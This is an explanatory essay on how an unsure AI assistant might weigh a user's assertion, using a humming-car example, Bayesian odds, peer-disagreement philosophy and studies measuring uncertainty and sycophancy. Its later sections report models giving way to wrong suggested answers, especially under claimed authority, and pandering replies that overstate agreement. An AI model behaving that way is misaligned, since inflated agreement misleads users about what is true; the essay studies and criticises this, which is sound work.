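# How an AI assistant should respond when it has no confident view and the user asserts one

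## What it means for an assistant to have no confident view

People often tell an AI assistant that something is true, for example that their landlord has broken the law or that the noise in their car is the wheel bearing. In many cases the assistant has no good grounds to agree or object, but it must still reply. It can admit that it is unsure, set out the evidence each way, ask a question, or move part of the way towards the user's view. Moving further than the evidence warrants is sycophancy, a well-known fault of the language models behind these assistants. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* that earlier tests for sycophancy overlooked how unsure the model was in the first place.

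### A noise in the car

Say a driver describes a hum that gets louder with speed and adds: "the noise is the wheel bearing". A worn bearing hums like that. So does an unevenly worn tyre, and so, now and then, do a few other parts. Suppose that the assistant, before taking any account of what the driver thinks, gives the bearing a probability of 0.4, the tyre 0.4 and everything else together 0.2. (The numbers are invented and a mechanic might quarrel with them.)

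Each of these is a credence, which is how probable the assistant takes a claim to be on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rules. Credences cannot be negative, and credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true must sum to 1. One argument for these rules uses bets. Suppose a credence of 0.4 that the bearing is at fault makes it acceptable to pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. An assistant with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three possibilities would then pay $110 for three tickets, only one of which pays out, and would lose $10 whatever the mechanic found.

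A single number, the Shannon entropy, measures how widely the credences spread:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and p(a) is the credence in each. Certainty in one answer gives 0 bits. Three equally probable answers give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the most that three answers allow. For the driver's noise, the bearing and the tyre contribute 0.529 bits each and the remainder 0.464, for a total of 1.52 bits. That is close to the maximum, even though the assistant knows enough to single out two likely causes from all the parts of a car that can make a noise.

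An assistant has no confident view when none of its credences is high enough, given the stakes, for it to assert the answer plainly. A credence of 0.8 that the tyre is at fault might be enough to say "have the tyres looked at first", but not "it's only a tyre, carry on driving", because the remaining 0.2 includes the possibility of a bearing that could fail on the motorway.

The assistant's baseline answer is what it would say to the same question if the user had asserted nothing. Here that would be something like "probably a bearing or a tyre, and the description doesn't settle which". The baseline answer doesn't appear in the conversation itself, so a tester has to ask the question again in a fresh conversation, leaving out the driver's diagnosis. Otherwise, if the assistant replies "yes, sounds like the bearing", the tester can't tell whether the diagnosis changed its answer, since it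 might have picked the bearing anyway.

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its claims are true. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) ≈ p for every p from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the true answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. About 40% of the answers that a calibrated assistant gives with 40% confidence are therefore right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so if an assistant is 40% confident that a hum comes from the bearing and it turns out to come from the tyre, that doesn't show that the 40% was a mistake. An assistant can also be calibrated without its confidence being informative. If it identifies about 40% of noises correctly and gives 40% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate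 its good guesses from its bad ones.

Any credences a model has come from training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so that it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. They then train it to imitate example conversations. After that, people compare replies and pick the one they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score well. Lambert (2025) describes each stage of this process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists choosing preferred replies among its crowd workers' tasks. Developers also use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check: the model attempts a sum or a piece of code, and training strengthens whatever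 led to a correct result. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, to think before they answer. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of reinforcement learning by what scores the replies, which is a learned model in preference training and a program, such as a unit test, in the other. No program can check what is humming in a particular car, so preference ratings presumably do more to shape how an assistant talks about it.

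### Four kinds of not knowing

When an assistant replies "I'm not sure", the words can stand for four quite different conditions.

The assistant may lack knowledge that other people have. For example, the driver's model of car may have a known fault in its front hubs, which the manufacturer described in a bulletin that the assistant never learned, or learned badly. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, which Guo and colleagues trace to gaps in a model's knowledge or capabilities. Better training would close the gap, and a search might too.

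An assistant may also have no confident view because nobody knows the answer yet. If the bearing is worn, even a mechanic with the wheel in hand could only give odds on whether it will last until spring. Some of this uncertainty is what the same literature calls aleatoric, meaning that it remains however good the model is. Even a better assistant should not have a firm answer here.

The assistant is unsure what causes the hum mostly because it lacks facts about the user's situation. It may know everything in the workshop manual about bearings and tyres and still not know how old these tyres are, or whether the hum changes when the car turns. The technical vocabulary fits this case badly. The uncertainty is irreducible for a model that has only the driver's sentence, because no amount of training would reveal the tread on one particular tyre, yet the driver could easily reduce it by supplying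 half of the missing facts in a minute.

An assistant may also lack a confident view on a question of value. Another user writes: "It's wrong to put your mother in a home if you could look after her yourself." Some facts are relevant, such as how the mother would fare in each place and how hard caring for her would be on her child. But two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about what grown children owe their parents, and waiting for more information will not settle that. It is also unclear whether a credence makes sense here. Someone who believes in moral truths can sincerely assign the claim a credence of 0.5, while someone who thinks such sentences express a commitment will find the number odd.

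Entropy does not distinguish these conditions, because an assistant's entropy could be 1.52 bits in any of them. Real questions also combine them. The answer to "Can I drive to work on it tomorrow?" depends on what the noise is, how long the part will hold, and how much risk it is right to impose on other people on the road.

### Fifty per cent, and suspended judgement

A credence also may not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose the question is only whether a bad bearing is causing the noise, and the assistant's credence is 0.5. That figure might be based on repair records for 1,000 cars with the same hum, 500 of which had a bad bearing, or on no evidence at all. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, and the difference appears only when new evidence arrives. Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every underlying rate of bad bearings as equally likely, gives a credence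 of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s bad bearings in n cars. With no records, the credence is 1/2, and one car with a bad bearing raises it to 2/3. With 500 bad bearings in 1,000 cars, it is also 1/2, but one more bad bearing raises it only to 502/1,003, or about 0.5005.

A 50% credence based on no evidence is arbitrary as well as fragile. It relies on the Principle of Indifference, the norm of spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to, which philosophers have long disputed. In the car example, splitting credence evenly between "the bearing" and "not the bearing" gives the bearing 0.5, but splitting it evenly among bearing, tyre and other gives it 0.33, even though the assistant knows no more in one case than in the other. An assistant that replies "fifty-fifty" with no evidence is mostly reporting how it happened to divide up the possibilities.

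An assistant with no confident view might do better to suspend judgement. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a settled sort of indecision that leaves room for leaning to one side. It takes more than having no belief, since cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson but had not suspended judgement about it. It also takes more than having considered the matter. Friedman imagines two readers who meet the question of whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that there is no evidence to go on and suspends judgement. The other starts to think about it but forgets the question when the plumber calls, and so has no belief about the matter but has not suspended judgement either.

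Friedman argues that suspending judgement is not just having a middling credence, and del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, lays out one of her arguments. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths. Credences in them cannot sum to more than 1, so some exact lengths must get a credence of 0. But with no evidence about the table, it is surely permissible to suspend judgement on whether it measures exactly 2 metres. Suspension can then go with a credence of 0, so it is not the same thing as a credence somewhere between 0 and 1. Del Rio accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument, because it looks incoherent to be certain that the table is not exactly 2 metres long while suspending judgement on whether it is. Del Rio also objects that the argument conflates two ways of having no evidence. A man with a mystery ticket, who cannot tell whether it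 belongs to a lottery at all, knows less than a woman who knows that hers is one of infinitely many with a single winner. That objection seems right. An assistant that knows the usual causes of a hum at speed is more like the woman, while an assistant asked about a part it has never come across is in the man's position.

Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds that people suspend judgement about questions, not propositions. Someone who lacks the concept of sulphur, and so can't grasp every possible answer, can still suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of. Similarly, by giving 0.2 to "everything else", the assistant can leave open what is humming without listing every part that might be. The driver's sentence changes the question from "what is making the noise?" to "is it the bearing?", with credences of 0.4 and 0.6. This lowers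 the entropy from 1.52 bits to 0.97, although the assistant has learned nothing about the car.

Friedman goes further and argues that suspending judgement involves an interest in the answer, much as curiosity does. Her opponent Matthew McGrath objects that a person can suspend judgement and give up inquiring at the same time, for example because the evidence is a mess and better evidence may arrive next year. Friedman replies that curiosity can be inactive too. Elsewhere, in *Being Neutral*, McGrath remarks that epistemologists usually treat "agnosticism", "withholding" and "suspension of judgment" as names for one thing. The dispute matters in practice for an assistant. Leaving the question of the hum open naturally goes with trying to find out more, but there may be little left to find out about the bearing's chances of lasting until spring.

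Whether a language model has attitudes at all is a separate and much harder question, but an assistant can still behave like the interrupted reader. It may say "It could be a number of things" after comparing the causes, or as a stock phrase without comparing them, and the driver cannot tell which from the words.

### Measuring a model's uncertainty

Researchers have to estimate the 0.4 because the model doesn't store it explicitly. They mostly use stated confidence, token probabilities or repeated sampling.

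Asking a model how confident it is takes the least computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this *stated confidence* needs only one run of the model and its text output. The numbers can be very unreliable. Jenane and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on general-knowledge questions and found an expected calibration error of 42%. This measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The model's confidence also ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Prompting it to reason first lowered the error to 34% and raised the ranking figure to 66%. Larger models tend to do better, but they may still have problems. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already favours.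 One format tested there makes the model spread probabilities summing to 1 over several candidates, including "None of the above", so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. For the driver, that means asking for the chances of bearing, tyre and other together, rather than only how sure the model is that it's the bearing.

Stated confidence has a further weakness when somebody else supplies the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models ready-made answers and asked them only for the probability that each was correct. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. They did not tell the models who had written the answers, so deference to a user does not explain the result. The result is still relevant when a driver offers a diagnosis, because that is also a ready-made, plausible answer.

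*Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. They can be used instead of the model's own report of its confidence, but plain text output does not include them. They also mix up meaning and wording, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, because "wheel bearing" and "hub bearing" compete for probability although they name the same part. Raw sequence probabilities depend on length too. Kim and Kang corrected for length and found another problem when they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a best guess and a probability. With the same answers, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and data set on the bare question, and overconfident in all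 20 on the longer prompt. Rescaling would not fix this, because the order of the answers also changed. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a token probability means rather little unless the prompt is reported with it.

*Repeated sampling* puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in its output, and counts the answers. Guo and colleagues did this 100 times per question for open models, and 50 times for GPT-5.4 because of the cost, then put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. If the answer was the bearing in 40 of 100 replies, the tyre in 40 and something else in 20, the entropy would be 1.52 bits. Differences in wording can again distort the result. If half of the bearing replies used "hub bearing" and were counted as a separate answer, the entropy would rise to 1.92 bits, although the uncertainty about the car would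 be the same. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together only if a model trained for such comparisons judges that each entails the other. Sampling can also be combined with stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the confidence stated in the samples that reached the majority answer.

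Samples can all agree on a false answer, since a model that has learned something false may repeat it 100 times out of 100, for an entropy of zero. The counts also may not match the model's credences. An assistant with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that always names the most likely cause will name the bearing every time and look certain. Guo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made the same choice every time on roughly 90% of their multiple-choice questions.

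Jenane and colleagues stress that entropy in bits is not a probability of error. To get one, they use questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each entropy score into a chance of being wrong, a method known as Platt scaling. The conversion becomes less reliable the less those questions resemble the new one, so a curve fitted to trivia questions may not work well for a question about a noise in a car.

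The timing of the samples also matters. Guo and colleagues, who studied when models give in to pushback, took their samples before any pushback began. If the prompt had included the driver's diagnosis all 100 times, the count would reflect both the assistant's own view of the hum and its readiness to agree.

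## How much a user's assertion should count as evidence

When a driver says "the noise is the wheel bearing", the assistant learns only that somebody who has heard the noise blames the bearing. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Kelly compares other people's judgements to litmus paper in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid because it reliably indicates one, and a forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain for the same reason. The driver's opinion is also evidence, and its strength depends on how reliable the driver is.

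### The odds calculation

A credence of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a credence of 0.4 means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. With odds, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, apply it to the case where the evidence is another person's opinion:

odds after the assertion = odds before it × likelihood ratio

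The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say a lay driver would blame the bearing with probability 0.6 if it is at fault and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the odds double from 2/3 to 4/3, which raises the assistant's credence from 0.4 to 0.57. A mechanic who has heard the car might blame the bearing with probability 0.8 if it is at fault and 0.1 if it is not. That ratio is 8, which would raise the credence from 0.4 to 0.84. A driver who is only repeating a web page the assistant has already counted would be about as likely to blame the bearing either way, so the assertion should barely change the credence.

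| Who says "bearing" | Probability if it is the bearing | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New credence, from 0.40 | New credence, from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay driver | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.095 |
| Mechanic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Driver repeating a page already counted | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.055 |

The lay driver's assertion raises a credence of 0.40 by 0.17, a credence of 0.05 by less than 0.05, and a credence of 0.95 by about 0.02. A likelihood ratio of 2 has the largest effect on a credence of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the shift in this example, from 0.40, is close to the largest possible.

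These probabilities are invented, and a real assistant would have to guess them. Easwaran and colleagues point out that people are usually in the same position. Someone who has just met a professor from Helsinki can't already have credences about what that professor thinks. An assistant reading a stranger's first message can only estimate how reliable people who write such messages tend to be.

It also helps to consider each possible cause separately. If drivers are equally likely to blame the bearing wrongly whether the real fault is the tyre or something else, the lay driver's assertion changes the credences in bearing, tyre and other from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. But drivers may mistake tyres for bearings more often than they mistake other things for bearings. If they say "bearing" with probability 0.4 when it is the tyre and 0.1 when it is something else, the ratio for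 "bearing or not" is still 2, but the credences become 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05. The tyre is then nearly as likely as before, and the assertion mostly lowers the credence in other causes.

An assertion can be strong evidence even for a claim that seemed very unlikely, because some claims are very hard to make by mistake. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines a million-ticket lottery in which players must add three printed numbers to find their entry. One person does the sum and finds that a friend's ticket has lost, but the friend does the same sum and announces a win. The first person was 99.9999% confident that the ticket would lose, and should now be far less confident, because few addition mistakes would produce the winning number. Similarly, an assistant might give a probability of 0.001 to a loose cable tie brushing against the wheel. If the driver reports exactly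 that, the report is probably right, because hardly anybody would come up with it otherwise.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) stress in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether an update is warranted depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how things turn out. If the garage finds a worn tyre, it was still reasonable for the assistant to move to a probability of 0.57 that the bearing was at fault.

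### Informed, sincere and independent

The argument that an unsure assistant should give weight to the user can be set out in steps:

1. The assistant has no confident view on whether the bearing is at fault.
2. Drivers are more likely to believe that the bearing is at fault when it is than when it isn't.
3. This driver believes what they are saying.
4. The belief rests on something that the assistant has not already counted.
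5. So the assistant should raise its credence in the bearing, and by more than if it had been nearly certain either way.

An assistant's uncertainty affects only how far a user's assertion shifts its view. Whether the assertion is evidence, and how strong that evidence is, depends on the user.

Drivers know how their car usually sounds and can hear a change that is hard to convey in a typed description. But the likelihood ratio depends on whether their diagnoses vary with the fault. A driver who blames the bearing for every hum will be right whenever the bearing is at fault, but the ratio is still 1, because the driver would also blame the bearing if a tyre were at fault. A person's confidence in a claim can even be a reason to doubt it. Easwaran and colleagues discuss such "anti-experts", giving a political pundit as an example.

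People also say things they don't believe. The driver may want written support for a warranty claim, or may be testing whether the assistant will agree with anything. Suppose one person in ten would say "bearing" whatever the fault. The probability that a lay driver says "bearing" becomes 0.64 if the bearing is at fault and 0.37 if it isn't, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. For the mechanic, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.19, and the ratio falls from 8 to 4.3. The same rate of insincerity weakens strong evidence more, because strong evidence depends mainly on people rarely making the claim when it is false.

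Independence is harder to judge. The assistant's training text presumably included plenty about humming cars, so a driver who has read the same advice adds little to the baseline answer. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If a friend who hasn't seen a forecast reports a credence of 0.8 in sunshine, the others learn nothing new. The friend's credence is evidence only if it differs from the 0.8 they all started with.

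Opinions can also overlap with each other. In another of their examples, someone with a credence of 0.8 meets two people who each have 0.6. Combining the three independent opinions gives 0.9. If the two had already updated on each other's opinions, treating their new credences as independent would give 0.95, because it would count each of their original opinions twice. An assistant can easily make the same mistake with one persistent user. Three passengers who listened separately and all blamed the bearing would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, the same as the mechanic's. One driver who says "bearing" three times still has a ratio of about 2, because anyone who has said it once is likely to repeat it whatever the fault is.

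### Claimed expertise, stated confidence and reasons

An assistant usually can't check whether a user who writes "I'm a mechanic, and it's the bearing" is a mechanic, but it can allow for both possibilities. Suppose that half the people who say this are mechanics and the rest diagnose no better than lay drivers. On average, they would blame the bearing with probability 0.7 when it is at fault and 0.2 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.5, which raises the assistant's credence that the bearing is at fault from 0.40 to 0.70. (Averaging the two groups' ratios, 2 and 8, would give 5 and overstate the evidence.) If nine in ten are mechanics, the ratio is 6.5 and the credence rises to 0.81. Details in the message can change the estimated share of mechanics. Someone who describes rocking the wheel by hand to feel for play is more likely to be a mechanic than someone who merely claims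 to be one.

Users may also say how sure they are. Easwaran and colleagues propose a simple rule for this, called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If one person has a credence of p and the other has q, the new credence is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This amounts to multiplying the two people's odds. An assistant at 0.4 that meets a driver who is 90% sure would go from odds of 2/3 to odds of 6, or a credence of 0.86. That is further than the mechanic moved it, because the rule assumes that people report a credence of q with a probability proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. Reports of "90% sure" would then be nine times as common among drivers with a bad bearing as among drivers with a good one, which seems far too trusting of a lay driver. Easwaran and colleagues suggest repairs such as raising the other person's odds to a power that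 reflects how sensitive that person is to the truth. A power of one half turns the driver's 9 into 3 and gives 0.67, but somebody still has to choose the power. If a driver says "definitely" about everything, the word adds no evidence beyond the assertion itself.

The assistant also has to apply Upco to every possible cause at once. Suppose a driver says "it's the bearing or the tyre, fifty-fifty". If the assistant considers only whether it is the bearing, the driver's credence of 0.5 has no effect, and the assistant stays at 0.4. If it considers all three causes (bearing, tyre and other), the same report eliminates "other" and raises the assistant's credence in the bearing to 0.5.

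*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) starts from the fact that people often hear an opinion without hearing the evidence behind it. When the opinions are about objective chances, such as how often a certain hum means a bad bearing, multiplying them with Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For example, if two garages start with no preference among the possible rates and each spreads its credence over them based on its own repair records, multiplying those credences gives the same result as pooling the records.

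A driver's opinion is partly a substitute for evidence the listener hasn't heard, so it loses most of its value once the driver gives the reason. Suppose the driver says "it's the bearing, because the hum gets louder when I steer left", and the hum changes like this with 70% of bad bearings and 10% of other faults. The ratio for the steering test is 7, which raises the credence to 0.82. Multiplying again by the lay driver's 2 would raise it to 0.90, but that would count the steering test twice, because the driver's opinion is based on it.

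An assertion given with a bad reason can be weaker evidence than one given with no reason. A stranger who gives no reason might have a good one or a bad one, and the ratio of 2 is an average over both cases. If the driver adds "because that's what it was on my last car", the assistant knows the reason is weak and should stay close to 0.40.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have written a lot about how to respond when an epistemic peer, someone about as good as oneself at judging the question, disagrees. Christensen's best-known case is a restaurant bill. Two friends who have been equally accurate in the past divide the bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. If the second friend's answer were $450, more than the whole bill, the first wouldn't need to lose confidence,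 because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hasn't done it. Christensen's general rule is to judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute, which rules out arguing "The answer is $43, so my friend is wrong."

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view. It holds that people who discover a disagreement should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the question through, given a disagreement in those circumstances. The circumstances include how confident each person is. Despite its name, the view also covers disagreements with people one considers better or worse judges than oneself. Elga argues for it with the example of two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If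 one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, that friend could become almost certain of being the better judge just by counting disagreements, without checking any results, which is absurd.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose they share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One of them has a credence of 0.2, and the other misreads the evidence and has 0.8. If equal weight means averaging, both should move to 0.5, however strongly the evidence favours one of them. Averaging would also make it reasonable for two people to settle on 0.8 if the evidence supported 0.3 and they had misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts the original evidence and the opinions together. Kelly still accepts that a mathematician with a valid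 proof should lose some confidence if every colleague judges it unsound.

Easwaran and colleagues keep the idea of treating peers alike but reject averaging for other reasons. One is that the result depends on the order in which people meet. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who averages first with a person at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends up at 0.6, but the reverse order gives 0.525. Another is that averaging can't make two people more confident than either was alone. In an example they take from Christensen, two doctors independently favour the same dose of a drug, with credences of 0.97 and 0.96. Each should become more confident on hearing from the other, and multiplying the odds gives 0.998.

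### When only one party holds a view

In most of these cases both people have made up their minds, but an unsure assistant has no answer of its own. Kelly touches on this with an atheist whose credence that God exists is 0.1 and an agnostic whose credence is 0.5. Splitting the difference would take both to 0.3. Under Upco, a credence of 0.5 has no effect on the result, so both would end up at 0.1. An assistant at 0.5 that meets a driver at 0.9 would move to 0.7 by averaging and to 0.9 by Upco.

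Which view is closer to right depends on why the assistant is unsure. If it hasn't heard the car, its 0.5 isn't a reason to doubt the driver, and it should multiply its odds by a ratio that reflects how reliable such drivers are. Even Kelly agrees that a third party who has only other people's opinions should rely on them. But if the assistant and the driver have both read the same inconclusive report from a garage, the assistant's uncertainty is a judgement about that report, and the driver who concludes "so it's the bearing" may have misread it. Kelly's view seems the better guide here, because averaging would make the report's contents irrelevant as soon as two parties had opinions about it. Under Christensen's rule, though, the assistant still can't dismiss the driver just for reaching a firmer conclusion than its own. It needs a separate reason, for example that people with a worrying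 noise tend to settle on one cause too early.

Elga notes that his horse-race argument counts against giving one's own judgement too little weight as well as too much. An assistant that settled every disagreement in the user's favour would build up a record in which users were nearly always right, even though nobody had checked who was right in any of the cases.

### Deferring to an authority

Sometimes you should simply adopt another person's credence. Elga calls someone an *expert* for you if learning that they have a credence of x in something would give you a credence of x in it too, and uses the local weather forecaster as an example. This involves deferring to both the forecaster's information and the forecaster's judgement, but you can defer to the judgement without deferring to the information. Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know,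 puts the chance of rain at 5%. You should then believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a *guru*. Your credence in rain should be P′(rain | X), where P′ represents the forecaster's credences and X is what you know and the forecaster doesn't.

A good mechanic who hasn't seen the manufacturer's bulletin about faulty hubs could be a guru for an assistant that has, meaning the assistant should defer to what the mechanic would conclude if told about the bulletin. Most drivers have information that the assistant lacks, but not necessarily better judgement about what it means. The assistant can therefore take a driver's word for what a car's hum sounds like and when it started, and still work out the likely cause for itself.

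Easwaran and colleagues describe when full deference makes sense. Two people share everything they know and agree on a credence, and then one of them goes away and gathers more evidence. The one who stayed behind should adopt whatever credence the other brings back. So if the assistant and a mechanic agree on 0.4, and the mechanic then spins the wheel by hand and comes back with 0.9, the assistant should also move to 0.9, provided it trusts the mechanic's judgement. Elga thinks such complete trust is rarely reasonable. Nobody should follow a forecaster who is confident that it will rain eggplants, and even someone with a perfect adviser should be less than certain of their own ability to pick good advisers, which is a serious limit for an assistant that can't see who is typing.

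Questions of value are harder still, because nobody can check a user's record on them without already taking sides. This is true when a user says it is wrong to put your mother in a home if you could look after her yourself. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. An assistant that has no view on the related questions lacks such grounds for either trusting or discounting what the user says. It also already knows that many thoughtful people hold each view, so hearing from one more of them should hardly move it. But it does learn that this user feels a strong duty to care for a parent at home, which bears on what advice would help.

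## Partial deference and how it differs from sycophancy

An assistant shows partial deference when it raises its confidence in the user's claim by as much as the user's assertion warrants, and tells the user it has done so. In the humming car example, which uses invented figures, the assistant's credence that the wheel bearing is at fault rises from 0.40 to 0.57 when a lay driver blames it.

A good reply might be, "I couldn't tell from the description whether it was a wheel bearing or a worn tyre. You've heard it and I haven't, so I lean slightly towards the bearing, but I'd have the tyres checked before paying for a new bearing." A bad reply would be, "Yes, that's the wheel bearing. You'll want to replace it soon." Most drivers would take that to mean the assistant is at least 90% sure. To get from 0.40 to 0.90, the assistant has to multiply its odds by 13.5, but a lay driver's word justifies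 a factor of 2, and even a mechanic's justifies only 8. The excess is sycophancy, even if the garage then finds a worn bearing.

The assistant can also adjust its view by the right amount but mislead the user by not saying why. Suppose it says only "probably the bearing, a bit better than even" to a driver who was 60% sure. If the driver treats this as an independent opinion with odds of 4 to 3 and multiplies it by their own odds of 3 to 2, they get 2 to 1, or 67%. But the assistant's own opinion before it heard the driver's was 40%, and combining that with the driver's 60% gives 50%. The driver becomes more sure when they should have become less sure, because the assistant's answer already included their opinion and they counted it twice. Saying "I'm leaning that way partly because you are" would prevent this.

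A reply that moves only part of the way toward the user's view can still be dishonest. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes an employee whose boss is convinced that a deal will close. The employee has met the clients and is nearly certain that it won't, but tells the boss there is still hope. This reply falls well short of agreement, but it is still sycophantic because the boss's conviction adds nothing to what the employee learned from the clients.

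### Politeness and borrowed premises

A reply defers when it makes the user's claim seem more likely, which politeness alone doesn't do. "That's a sensible thing to suspect, and I'd have wondered about it too, but I can't tell it from a tyre" is polite but doesn't defer at all. Botas and colleagues measure what a reply conveys by asking how much someone who sincerely said it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. Kind words that don't change that price are only polite. The employee's "still hope" raises the price, so it does defer.

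Giving way on facts and flattering the user may also be separate inside models. Shapira and colleagues disabled some of the weights that make two small models give way on facts, and the models did not consistently become less flattering. Llama-3.1-8B's score for positive feedback on mathematics answers rose from 47 to 57, and its tendency to validate users' personal views barely changed.

An assistant can also adopt a premise for the sake of a task. If a driver asks "assuming it's the bearing, what would the repair cost?", the assistant can estimate the price without becoming any more confident that the bearing is at fault. Botas and colleagues give the example of someone who wants talking points for a debate in favour of school uniforms. Writing them would not be sycophantic. They contrast this with a doctor who says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for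 a report supporting discharge. The doctor needs the premise to be true, so an assistant that doubts it should say so. A driver who writes "book me in for a new wheel bearing" also needs the premise to be true, though less is at stake. The assistant can write the message and add a line asking the garage to check the tyres first.

Models often fail to do this. Botas and colleagues wrote prompts about 349 propositions, varying how convinced the user sounded, and had other models rate how strongly each prompt and reply supported the proposition. A Pander Score of 20 means the reply's support shifts about a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log-odds. In conversation, flagship models in August 2026 scored from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user gave an instruction that rested on the claim, the same models scored from +17 to +70, even though the researchers kept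 only instructions where the truth of the claim mattered. All 18 models tested scored higher on instructions than in conversation.

The study used propositions about which users were very unlikely to know anything the model didn't, so the right score is zero. Zero would be the wrong score for questions about a noise in the user's own car, because the assistant would be ignoring the only person who has heard it.

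### When an unsure model gives way

Guo and colleagues built MUSE to test how much of a model's giving way comes from its uncertainty. They used four sets of 631 to 921 ten-option questions, on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They tested six open models and GPT-5.4, which answered 300 questions from each set. First they measured each model's entropy on every question by repeated sampling. Then they cut the question to four options, the correct one and three random wrong ones, and let the model choose. Finally they offered another random wrong answer with the words "Consider this alternative option" and asked the model to decide between that and its first choice.

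The table shows the percentage of questions on which models switched to the new option. The first number in each cell is for questions where all the samples had agreed, and the second is for the rest.

| Question set | Average of seven models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.9 → 48.2 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 10.4 → 14.8 |
| Treatment | 24.5 → 35.1 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 10.9 → 11.0 |
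| Economics | 10.1 → 37.6 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 5.6 → 12.4 |
| Business | 16.2 → 29.9 | 10.0 → 53.6 | 13.9 → 29.9 | 4.9 → 4.6 |

Models switched more often when they were unsure, but the size of the increase varied widely. In economics, Llama's switch rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2% when it was unsure, while Olmo's rate hardly changed on treatment or business. The degree of uncertainty also mattered. In economics, Llama and Qwen 2.5 32B switched nearly every time as entropy approached 2 bits.

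Guo and colleagues then varied the suggestion. Models switched more often when the suggested answer was the wrong one they had picked most often during sampling. They also generally switched more when the prompt said "I believe the correct answer is" the new option, and more still when it attributed that option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. The added authority mainly raised Mistral's and Qwen's switching rates on questions where their sampled answers had agreed, but it affected GPT-5.4 only as uncertainty grew.

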